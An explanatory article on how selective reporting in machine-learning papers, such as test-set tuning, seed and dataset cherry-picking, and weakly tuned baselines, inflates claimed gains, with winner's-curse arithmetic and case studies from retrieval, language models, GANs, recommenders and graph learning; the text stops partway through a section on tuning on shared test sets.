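# Selective reporting in machine-learning and signal-processing papers: how tuning constants and test sets chosen per paper inflate claimed gains

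## How choices inside one paper change the gain it reports

Selective reporting is the practice of publishing the results that favour a new method while leaving out the attempts, settings or data on which it did less well. A typical machine-learning or signal-processing paper proposes a method and prints a table in which that method beats earlier ones by some margin, called the gain. The people who invented the method usually run the comparison too. They choose its settings, its competitors' settings, the data and the scoring rule, and each choice can make the gain larger than anyone else would get on new data, even when nobody intends to deceive.

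### From an idea to a results table

Two hypothetical researchers want a program that names the bird species in a short sound recording. The usual tool is a neural network, a program with many adjustable values that a training procedure sets from examples with known answers. The researchers propose filtering out background noise before each recording goes into the network.

The researchers download a public collection of 10,000 recordings, each labelled with its species. The network learns from 8,000 of them, the training set. Another 1,000 form the validation set, which the researchers use to choose between versions of their method. The last 1,000 are the test set, which supplies the score for the paper and should play no part in any earlier choice. The researchers need it because the version that scores best on the validation set does so partly by suiting those particular recordings. Only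 recordings that had no influence on the program give a fair estimate of how it will do in a new wood. The score is accuracy, the percentage of recordings whose species the program names correctly.

A test collection and measure shared by several groups form a benchmark. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 survey papers on faulty evaluation, define a benchmark as a dataset with a scoring rule, framed as an indicator of progress on some wider task. They describe a typical paper's argument as a chain, any link of which can fail: an idea leads to a trained model, the model to a test score, the score to an improvement over existing methods, and the improvement, readers hope, to better results on real problems.

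A hyperparameter is a setting that someone fixes before training or running a method, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's values. The filter's hyperparameters include the loudness threshold below which sound counts as noise, the number of seconds it keeps around each call, and the standard length to which it pads short clips with silence. A tuning constant is any number that researchers set by trying values, whether in the method or in its preprocessing (the steps that prepare the data). Liao and colleagues point out that papers often omit such details, although the effect can be large. A bundle of small adjustments raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older image classifier, by four percentage points on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, and put it ahead of newer designs.

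The researchers also need a baseline, the existing method they compare the new one with. Here it is the same network without the filter. (In compression research the baseline is called the anchor, a reference encoder in an exact version with exact settings. Authors report the gain as a BD-rate, the average percentage difference in bits between two compression programs at equal measured quality.) The finished table has two rows, 80.0% for the plain network and 80.8% for the network with the filter. A reader will take the 0.8-point difference as the gain from the filter.

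### Four routes to an inflated gain

Suppose the researchers tried 20 combinations of threshold and padding, scored all 20 on the test set and reported the best. This is test-set tuning, which means choosing settings by their score on the same data used for the reported result. A less obvious form is to track the test score during training and keep the version of the network that scored highest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) traces this habit even to the official example code of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

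Researchers can also raise a reported score by choosing among random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training, such as a network's starting values. The spread of scores when only seeds or data splits change is called run-to-run variation. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the gain from trying ten seeds and keeping the best on 2,047 tabular datasets. The average gain was 0.045 in AUC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation of two classes gets 1. The gain disappeared once a dataset had 5,000 rows, which is consistent with pure luck. Trying enough seeds can produce a gain on large benchmarks too. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, cite a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet from picking the best of 10,000 seeds.

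The researchers could also leave every setting alone and choose which collections of bird recordings to report. They might run the filter on six collections and report only the three where it helps. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a fictional paper that uses real results. The archive holds signals for classification experiments, such as heartbeats and outlines of leaves. The fictional paper introduces FQT, a measure of the distance between two signals, and reports that it beats the standard Euclidean distance on all 20 datasets shown. FQT is the Euclidean distance computed after discarding the first quarter of each signal, and this tuning constant of 25% has no justification. On all 85 datasets then in the archive, FQT wins on 19 and loses or draws on 66, if a win means at least one percentage point less error. On one dataset, it lowers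 accuracy by 23 points.

Choosing which datasets to report can make respectable methods look better too. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 common datasets. With the right choice of four datasets, a usual number in that field, six of the 13 methods (46%) could be presented as the best, and 77% as among the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. The paper uses "cherry-picking" for both deliberate and random selection, which is sensible because the resulting table is the same.

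Even with the same filter and data, the gain depends on how well the plain network in the table's other row is tuned. The researchers tried 20 combinations of settings for the filter but ran the plain network only once, at a learning rate its inventors had recommended for photographs. With a learning rate suited to sound, it might have reached 80.6%, and the gain would have been 0.2 points instead of 0.8. Liao and colleagues found that authors in many subfields tuned their baselines less carefully than their own methods. It is harder to say how much tuning is enough. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares algorithms for continuous control (tasks such as moving a simulated robot), using 200 hyperparameter trials for each pairing of algorithm and dataset. The best score came close to its final level within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of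 the algorithms took longer to settle. A group that stops tuning when its own method stops improving can therefore still rank the algorithms in the wrong order.

The last way a paper can change its reported gain is through the scoring rule. The researchers add a third row to their table, with a figure copied from a rival's paper. That paper counts a recording with two birds as correct only if the program names both, while the new paper gives credit for either. Both figures are accurate, but they can't be meaningfully compared because the rules differ. Similar problems occur in machine translation, which relies on BLEU, a score for the overlap between a program's translation and a human one. Liao and colleagues report that unstated choices, such as whether to lowercase the text first, can change the score by as much as 1.8. On one dataset, the top two systems were 0.14 apart. Leech and colleagues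 give an example from the launch of Google's Gemini model, which was tested on a set of school mathematics problems. Gemini answered each problem 32 times and the majority answer counted, but Google compared its score with one that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo got without that vote. Even when a paper states its metric, the choice of metric can affect which model ranks higher. Roth found that changing the metric reversed the ranking of models on 31% of his datasets.

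A single paper can combine all of these choices, and its results table looks the same as an honest one. Dau and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot tell whether the authors fixed their subset of datasets before seeing any results.

### The winner's curse in numbers

Tuning on the test set raises a score even when all settings are equally good, because the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's true performance. This effect is called the winner's curse, an idea from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most.

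Take the 20 combinations of threshold and padding and assume that the choice between them changes nothing: on an endless supply of recordings, every one would be right 80% of the time. On a test set of 1,000 recordings each scores near 80%, a little above or below depending on which recordings happen to be in the set. The typical size of that deviation, the standard error, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126,$$

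or 1.26 percentage points. If the researchers name one combination in advance, its score is right on average. The highest of 20 is too high on average, because they pick it for being high.

How much too high depends on the number of tries, $K$. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best one lies on average $\kappa_K$ standard errors above the truth, where

$$\kappa_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx.$$

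Here $\phi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of $x$. Any of the $K$ scores can be the highest. That score takes the value $x$ with density $\phi(x)$, and the chance that all the others fall below it is $\Phi(x)^{K-1}$. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula for any rank.

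The integral has to be computed numerically. In a table from the University of Washington, $\kappa_K$ is 0.56 for two tries, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. For larger numbers of tries, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a good approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, $(0.2069 \ln\ln K + 0.942)^4$, which is about 2.5 for 100 tries and 3.2 for 1,000. The first few tries therefore inflate the gain most. Another common approximation, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, is poor in the range that matters for a paper. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn that for four tries it gives 1.67 when the right value is 1.03.

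For the bird paper this means an excess of $1.87 \times 1.26$, or about 2.4 points. That would be three times the printed gain, from a choice that made no difference. It is also too pessimistic, because the 20 scores are far from independent. All 20 combinations face the same 1,000 recordings, and if the set happens to contain many loud, clear calls, every score goes up together. Write the score of combination $k$ as

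$$S_k = 0.8 + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_k\right),$$

where $Z_0$ is luck that all combinations share, $Z_k$ is luck that belongs to combination $k$ alone, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two scores. Picking the highest score cannot exploit $Z_0$, which is the same for all of them, so only the second term counts. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, worked out this reduction from the correlated case to the independent one. The average excess is then

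$$\kappa_K\,\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the last factor is $\sqrt{0.1}$, about 0.32, and the excess drops to about 0.75 points. Using a test set of 10,000 items divides every figure by about 3.2.

| Items in the test set | Standard error of one score | Average excess of the best of 20, independent scores | Average excess of the best of 20, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
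| 1,000 | 1.26 points | 2.4 points | 0.75 points |
| 10,000 | 0.40 points | 0.75 points | 0.24 points |

The bird researchers reported a gain of 0.8 points. Even if the filter did nothing, keeping the best of 20 tries on their 1,000 test recordings and comparing it with one run of the plain network would have produced an average gain of 0.75 points. If they had also tried five equally good learning rates for the plain network and kept the best, its score would have risen too, and the average gain would have been about 0.28 points. With 20 tries for each method, it would have been zero. The inflation therefore comes from the difference in the number of tries, at least when the two methods' scores are equally noisy.

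Real settings do differ in quality, so part of the gain from tuning is real. Hu and Tang derive that the real share of the winner's apparent advantage is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$, where $s$ is the spread of the true accuracies and $e$ is the spread of the luck particular to each setting. In the bird example, $e$ is 0.4 points. If the true accuracies of the 20 combinations also had a spread of about 0.4 points, the winner would appear to beat the average by about 1.06 points. Half of that would be real, but the results table would not show the split.

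Inflation of this size occurs in practice. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks that ranked 173 entries at the time. They looked at selection among competing systems rather than among choices inside one paper, but the arithmetic is the same. They redrew the tasks at random and reranked the entries thousands of times, and estimated that the joint leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The researchers also split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half, chose the top entry on one half and scored it again on the other. The two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

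Their calculation covers only the entries that people submitted. A company that tests several variants in private and publishes only the best has more chances of getting a high score by luck. In simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten variants and publishing only the best added about 100 points to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by users' votes.

Scores are inflated most when the test set is small. Hu and Tang ran an adaptive search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better, so each attempt builds on earlier winners. When the search used 16 items to choose versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Sixteen times as many items should cut the noise to a quarter, and the gap shrank to roughly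 that fraction, even though the formula assumes that attempts don't build on each other.

### Leakage and fraud

Leakage means that information about the test set gets into training. If the bird collection contains several recordings of one nightingale from one morning, and some land in the training set and some in the test set, the network can get the test recordings right by learning the hum of the nearby road. The network itself is then flawed, and the researchers have to train it again. With selective reporting, all 20 versions may have been trained on clean data and every score may be correct, but the problem is which one the researchers put in the table. Scoring the chosen version on fresh recordings would fix this, and printing all 20 scores would largely fix it too.

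The standard survey on leakage, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), found that it affected 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. Roth notes that Kapoor and Narayanan's running count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks.

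The literature does not separate leakage cleanly from selective reporting. Kapoor and Narayanan list eight types of leakage, and one of them is a test set that does not represent the target population, such as an autism study that left out borderline cases. That is hard to tell apart from choosing a convenient dataset. Roth goes further and counts choosing a model or a seed by its test score as "selection leakage". His measurements are a good reason to distinguish such selection from other leakage, whatever the terms used. Textbooks stress the error of preparing data with statistics from the whole dataset, including test items, but in his experiments this raised AUC by at most 0.005. Keeping the best of ten seeds raised it by nine times as much. He worked on tabular data and leaves open whether the same holds for images and text.

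Fraud means inventing or altering results. Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices that "fall short of outright research fraud" and include fabrication only for completeness. They also judge whether each practice could happen by accident. In their view, a researcher could accidentally tune a baseline too little or keep tuning after seeing the test score, but could not accidentally cut a benchmark down until their own method wins. Some people draw the line elsewhere, and Fregonara and colleagues mention an extreme position that test-set tuning is itself academic fraud. The arithmetic above can't help draw this line, because the excess is the same whether or not the author meant to mislead.

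Researchers who agree that these choices change reported gains still disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that much of the claimed progress in machine learning disappears when old methods get as much tuning as new ones. Others reply that tuning on a shared test set does little harm, as long as everyone does it and the goal is to rank methods. In image and video compression, some think the main problem is that researchers measure gains differently, so two percentage savings may not be comparable.

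## The view that much claimed progress disappears under equal tuning

The bird researchers tuned their filter but not the plain network, which could account for 0.6 of their 0.8-point gain. Critics think the same thing happens in a large share of papers. In their view, researchers tune the new method, compare it with a baseline that has default settings or a score copied from an old paper, and report the difference as progress.

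Let $M^*$ and $B^*$ be the scores that the new method and the baseline would reach with thorough tuning, and let $u_M$ and $u_B$ be the amounts by which the actual runs fall short of them. Leaving luck aside, the printed gain is

$$G = (M^* - u_M) - (B^* - u_B) = (M^* - B^*) + (u_B - u_M).$$

Readers want to know $M^* - B^*$, which is 0.2 points for the bird filter. The other term, $u_B - u_M$, measures only unequal tuning effort. Authors work hard to make $u_M$ small, but any time they spend making $u_B$ small shrinks their reported gain.

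A baseline can also be broken. Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, investigated a baseline that had scored 50%, no better than guessing. The baseline was LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and it had received only missing values at test time. Researchers would probably have looked for the bug if their own method had scored 50%.

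Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, point out that papers often compare new deep learning methods only with other deep learning methods. If the earliest of those beat a weak baseline, then even after a long series of gains, the newest method can still do worse than a simple one would if it were tuned.

### Text retrieval

The best-known evidence comes from research on search engines. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) studied ad hoc retrieval, the task of ranking the documents in a fixed collection for a new query. Researchers in this field share the test collections of TREC, an annual evaluation exercise, so scores on one collection are comparable across years. The study tabulated the scores in 108 papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008, without rerunning or tuning any system. Scores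 would have risen if each claimed improvement had built on earlier ones, but the study found little evidence of any rise. Many baselines scored below the median system originally entered at TREC, and only a handful of experiments beat the best original entry.

The best entry is a harsh standard because luck tends to inflate the top score in a large pool (the winner's curse). Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues raise this objection themselves in a short companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*. The objection doesn't apply to the median.

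Dozens of techniques can each produce a significant gain over a weak system without improving a strong one, if they all fix a fault that the strong system doesn't have. Suppose a weak search engine misses documents that use synonyms of the query's words. Several techniques can fix part of this problem, and each produces a gain over the weak engine. A strong engine already finds those documents, so the same techniques add little to it. Researchers call gains additive if they persist when the techniques are applied to a strong system.

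In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) found the claim of a decade without any improvement too strong, but their experiments supported the worry about baselines. The 2009 charts mixed experiments with short and long queries, and the line for the best TREC entry usually came from long ones. Among short-query experiments, published results beat the best short-query entry more than once on every collection they re-examined, and on two collections most of the results did. They also added techniques for diversifying search results to 71 systems of varying quality. A significant gain over a weak system was a poor predictor of a gain over a strong one, and sometimes the technique made the strong system worse. Testing on several weak systems did not solve this problem.

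Ten years after the first survey, little had changed. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) collected 109 papers that reported average precision on Robust04, a TREC collection with 249 queries. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are ranked near the top. In 60% of the papers, the best result was below that of RM3 with its default settings. RM3 is an older technique that adds words from the top-ranked documents to the query. Some of these papers weren't trying to raise effectiveness, so 60% overstates the failures a little. Only six papers beat the best TREC entry from 2004, and the highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009.

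Yang and his colleagues then added five neural ranking models to a well-tuned RM3 system. Four produced no significant improvement. The fifth, DRMM, raised average precision from 0.303 to 0.315, about half the gain in its original paper, where it had raised a weaker baseline from 0.255 to 0.279.

This study grew out of an opinion piece in which Lin (2018), one of its co-authors, accused neural retrieval papers of reporting gains over weak baselines. He withdrew the accusation in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), after rankers that used Google's BERT brought large and real improvements. BERT is a language model that learns from large amounts of text before it is trained for a particular task. The critics were right about the older papers, but their finding did not predict how well later neural methods would work.

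Old methods remain hard to beat in some settings. BM25 is a decades-old formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested it on questions about company documents, with decoys that were wrong but similar in meaning to the right answers. With ten documents per question, BM25 scored 81.9%, against 66.5% for dense retrieval, which compares meanings through a neural network. Such decoys favour exact word matching, so the result may not carry over to other questions. BM25's own scores can also be uncertain. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) found that the BM25 scores in the paper that introduced the BRIGHT benchmark differed from those that two standard toolkits initially gave.

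### Language models and image generators

Armstrong and Yang relied mostly on scores that others had published, but Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned the competing methods in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. They compared three designs for networks that predict the next word of a text: the LSTM, which dates from 1997; the recurrent highway network; and NAS, which a computer search had picked from thousands of candidates. For each design, an automatic tuner chose the learning rate and other hyperparameters using a validation set. All networks in a size class had the same number of adjustable values. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. The table gives test scores on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, for networks with 24 to 28 million adjustable values.

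| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, but the oldest, the LSTM, improved most and went from last place to first. Retraining with new random seeds moved scores by about 0.4, and Melis and his colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The LSTM led the highway network by far more than that, but it led NAS by only 1.4. On a second collection, Wikitext-2, it led NAS by almost four points. The computer search had chosen the NAS design for its score on Penn Treebank, so some of its earlier success may have come from fitting that one collection well.

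Melis and his colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more extensively, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". In the formula above, that would mean $u_M$ was small and $u_B$ was large, though nobody intended it. A separate group reached a similar conclusion at the same time in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), where a plain LSTM with careful safeguards against overfitting reached 57.3 on Penn Treebank.

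The transformer has since replaced all three in nearly every large language model, but some papers still use low baselines. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a replication of seven papers that credited reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, with better reasoning in language models. The replication found no improvement. The papers had claimed gains because their "before" scores were well below those already published for the same models. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails outside those seven papers.

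Another large test compared generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair a network that produces images with one that tries to tell them from real ones. By 2017 there were many variants, each with a paper claiming an improvement. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, gave seven variants the same architecture and ran a random hyperparameter search for each one on four datasets. The experiments would take almost seven years on a single graphics processor. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from the original GAN paper.

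A variant that works at its first setting is more useful than one that needs a hundred trials to reach the same score. Lucic and his colleagues therefore also compared the variants at different tuning budgets, and advised authors to report the distribution of their results instead of the best one. They used one architecture for all variants, so they could not tell whether some variant would do better with a different one.

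A later project, *StudioGAN* (2022), put 30 GANs into one software library, evaluated them under the same conditions and listed practices that make comparisons unfair. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have since replaced GANs in much of image generation.

### Recommender systems and metric learning

Recommender systems suggest films, books or products based on users' past choices. Ferrari Dacrema and her colleagues found 18 suitable papers on neural recommendation methods from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. When a paper's code and data had not been published, they wrote to its authors and waited 30 days. They could reproduce only seven of the 18 papers.

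"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" (2019) tested seven neural recommendation methods with their inventors' own code, data and best settings. It compared them with simple methods, including a nearest-neighbour method that recommends items similar to those the user already chose. An automatic search tried 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to the simple ones. The seventh clearly beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

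The inventors of collaborative memory networks, for example, had reported the best score on every measure without saying how they had tuned the baselines. The hit rate measures how often an item the user chose is among the top five suggestions. On a collection of saved research articles, the memory network's hit rate was 0.807, while a simple graph-based method reached 0.823. On a collection of product reviews, the network scored 0.420 and the best of the other personalised methods 0.382, but recommending the most popular items to everyone, a method the original paper had not included, reached 0.543.

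A careless rerun is unlikely to explain the result, because the new methods kept the settings their inventors had chosen. However, 11 of the 18 papers dropped out, and the simple methods might have done better or worse against those. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reproduced 12 neural methods and found that simple methods could beat 11 of them.

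Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a shop, for example, can find a product from a customer's photograph. Papers in this field had claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) gave old and new methods the same network and tuning procedure, and most of the improvement disappeared. Many earlier papers had tested their new method on a newer network than the old method it was compared with. Many had also reported the highest test score reached during training, so equal tuning was only part of what the new evaluation changed. The group published its code as a library, so later researchers can run the older methods under equal conditions.

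### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Most of these studies are six to 17 years old, and their fields have changed since. The broadest recent survey concerns graph learning, which makes predictions about networks such as molecules or citations between papers. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. He then checked whether other papers had already reported a better score for the same baseline on the same dataset. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a value already available when the paper came out.

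His test for significance depended on what the papers reported. If both gave a standard deviation (the spread of scores over repeated runs), he used Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, at the 5% level. If only one did, he checked whether the other paper's score lay outside its 95% confidence interval. If neither did, he counted any difference as significant. He assumed four runs when a paper did not state the number of runs.

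Some of the 67.1% must be luck. Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons, so papers with more baseline results had more chances to fall short. If each baseline result has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse by luck, about 40% of papers with 20 such results would contain at least one, even if every baseline were tuned perfectly. The comparison value is also the best that any earlier paper had printed, so the winner's curse inflates it. With five earlier values to compare against, up to 12.5% of results from properly tuned baselines could fall significantly short of at least one. Ritzert's rate across all comparable results was 16.8%, which is higher but not overwhelmingly so.

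The system may also have merged results from different evaluation rules, or from methods that share a name but differ in detail, which would create false shortfalls. Almost everything it extracted was correct, but it caught only 63.9% of the results in a hand-checked sample of ten papers, so it must have missed some better values, which would hide real shortfalls.

The size of the shortfalls is better evidence than their number. Ritzert calculated how much of the gap between each baseline and the best known result on its dataset would have closed if the paper had used the better published score. For example, if a paper reports 80 for a baseline when another paper has already reported 85 and the best known result is 90, the better score closes half the gap. It closed at least half in 38.5% of cases. On one benchmark of molecules, a plain graph convolutional network, one of the field's basic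 methods, ranked first after retuning. The paper that introduced the benchmark had given it a much lower score, which made newer transformer methods look better than they were.

Shortfalls were rarer on the Open Graph Benchmark, where a public leaderboard makes better scores easy to find. This fits the idea that some authors don't know about the better scores, though the benchmark's common rules may also reduce mismatches.

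When many papers reuse the same stored results, inadequate tuning in those results can affect all of them. TabZilla, a benchmark for tabular data, provides scores for 18 models that were tuned under a time limit. At least five later studies compared their methods only with these stored scores. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) retuned one of the weaker models, a simple neural network, with 100 trials on each dataset. The retuned network beat all 18 original models on average.

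Besides running more trials, the winning version of the simple network used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on five different splits of the training data. It then averaged the predictions of the five resulting networks, and this average predicts better than a single network. With 100 trials but only one split, the simple network still ranked behind two of the original models. Part of the improvement therefore came from a better procedure, which the later studies could also have used for their baselines.

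In physics, machine-learning programs compete with conventional solvers for partial differential equations, which describe things like the flow of air or water. Conventional solvers can trade accuracy for speed, so comparing one run at very high accuracy with a rougher neural network makes the network look much faster than it would at equal accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers on fluid-related equations that claimed to beat a standard method, and judged that 60 of 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline. They also found signs that authors often leave out unfavourable outcomes and that negative results tend to stay unpublished. They decided what counted as weak, but their judgement is informed by established rules for comparing solvers.

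The evidence is thinner on feature selection, which means choosing which columns of a dataset to give to a model. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) examined 28 papers from 1994 to 2025, of which 25 allowed a count of wins. On average, the new methods beat every baseline on 78% of the datasets, and ten papers reported a win on every dataset. The average win rate fell from 100% in the papers before 2010 to 68.5% in those from 2020 onwards, while the average number of baselines rose from 2.6 to 7.7.

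New methods would also have a high win rate if they were simply better, or if journals rejected those that weren't. Ebiele and his colleagues picked the papers by hand and used the most favourable configuration from each. They report that the numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods together explain 33% of the variation in win rates. With three variables and only 25 papers, chance alone would explain about 12% on average. The pattern fits the critics' view, but the researchers did not retune any baselines.

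Careful tuning reduced the gains claimed for new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's values during training, but did not eliminate them. Papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares ten optimizers and tunes each separately. The speed-ups over a well-tuned AdamW were smaller than claimed, and they often shrank to about 1.1 times as the models grew. A saving of that size is still worthwhile for a training run that costs millions of dollars.

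### When the person who reruns the method tunes too little

Critics who rerun a method can make the same mistake they accuse its authors of, since they may have less time, less experience with the method or a poor copy of the code. This increases $u_M$ in the formula, so a real gain can disappear from the rerun just as a false one would.

The clearest example is RelArena, Hayler and his colleagues' benchmark for relational learning, which means making predictions from databases of linked tables such as customers, products and orders. RelArena reruns existing methods on 21 forecasting tasks, with a limited search over each method's settings. It reports Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons. Hayler and his colleagues also calculated ratings from scores already published by each method's developers or in earlier papers.

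| Method | Rating from published scores | Rating in RelArena's rerun | Settings tried per task, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelGNN | 1949 | 1503 | 10 |
| TabPFN-Rel | 1810 | 1851 | 3 |
| RelGT | 1806 | 1605 | 9 |
| GraphSAGE | 1691 | 1714 | 4 |
| LightGBM | 1324 | 1365 | 30 |

RelGNN, a graph neural network from 2025, fell by 446 points in the rerun. With a gap that large, the published version would be expected to beat the rerun version on about 93% of tasks. RelGNN and RelGT both build on GraphSAGE, an older graph method. Their published scores were higher than GraphSAGE's, but both ranked below it after the rerun.

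On its face this is a perfect case for the critics. The authors of RelGNN and RelGT had tuned their own methods and compared them with GraphSAGE scores that came from an untuned run. The authors had copied those scores from an earlier paper, a common practice in this field that Hayler and his colleagues admit to having followed themselves. (Translation research has the same problem with copied BLEU scores, and video compression with the settings of its anchors.)

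Hayler and his colleagues nevertheless don't conclude that RelGNN is worse than GraphSAGE. They think the drop comes largely from their own limited tuning budget. RelGNN's published settings vary along nine dimensions, and the values used there allow over 25,000 combinations, while RelArena tried ten. Ten random tries may be enough if many settings work well, since they have a 65% chance of including one of the best 10%. If only the best 1% work well, the chance is just under 10%. Tuning improved RelGNN over its default on 15 of the 21 tasks, which suggests that more tries might have helped further.

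The code is another possible cause. The RelGNN release included trained networks but no training scripts, so the RelArena team had to rebuild that part. On one task, predicting which users of a question-and-answer site will earn a badge, the rebuilt RelGNN had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.89 for GraphSAGE and 0.79 for a rule that used only each user's own past record. RelGNN's score is so low that it looks more like a failed run than a weak method. RelBench, the source of the tasks, had also corrected the labels of one task in early 2026, which lowered the scores of affected methods on that task by two to six points.

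It is also unclear whether 1949 is the right figure for RelGNN. Neither its paper nor its code explains how its authors chose the settings, and a public request for details was still unanswered when RelArena appeared. If they chose by validation score, the published result fairly represents a thoroughly tuned method. If they used test scores at all, some of the 446 points are due to the winner's curse. An outsider can't tell which happened, so the rerun doesn't settle the value of RelGNN.

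Hayler and his colleagues, who wrote RelArena, also have an interest in the outcome. Most of them work at Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN-Rel, the top-ranked method among those that went through the standard tuning. A company that runs its rivals' methods has the same incentive as the author of any other paper to make $u_M$ small only for its own method. The researchers declare this conflict and have published their code. GraphSAGE and LightGBM, two rival methods, did better in the rerun than in earlier papers, so the company has not neglected every method but its own.

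A rerun is most convincing when the new method does at least as well as it did in its own paper, because then $u_M$ has not grown. The Penn Treebank experiments pass this test, since the highway network and NAS both improved on their published scores and still lost to the LSTM. The recommender study largely avoids the problem by using the inventors' settings. On a third text collection, however, Melis and his colleagues trained for about a tenth as long as the highway network's inventors had. Their best highway network scored 1.30 bits per character, against a published 1.27 (lower is better), and they rightly did not present this as a failure to replicate.

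"Equal tuning" can mean the same number of trials or the same amount of computing time, and the two may produce different winners. On one RelArena task, RelGT needs more than 40 hours for its nine settings, while LightGBM finishes all its tuning in under 30 seconds. An equal number of trials would give RelGT thousands of times more computation, but if it had only as much time as LightGBM, it would not finish training once. RelArena compromised by giving faster methods more trials, and acknowledges that this does not solve the problem. Lucic and his colleagues accepted that an equal search favors methods with fewer hyperparameters, and considered this fair because practitioners face the same search when they use a method.

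## The view that tuning on a shared test set does little harm

Critics of weak baselines object when one method gets more tuning than another. Other researchers think that choosing settings by test score, which textbooks forbid, does little harm as long as nearly everyone does it. They think this raises all scores by a similar small amount, so the methods in a table keep their order, and that most readers only want to know which method is better.

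Let $a_M$ and $a_B$ be the accuracies that the new method and the baseline, with their chosen settings, would reach on endless new data. Let $o_M$ and $o_B$ be the amounts by which test-set tuning raises their printed scores. The printed gain is

$$G = (a_M - a_B) + (o_M - o_B).$$

If both groups tuned equally hard on the same test set, $o_M$ and $o_B$ are about equal and cancel, even when each is larger than the gain.

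Many groups tune this way. The organisers of ImageNet and of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, withhold the official test labels, so researchers report scores on the validation data and often tune on that data too. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known examples, including the original work on BERT and its successor RoBERTa.

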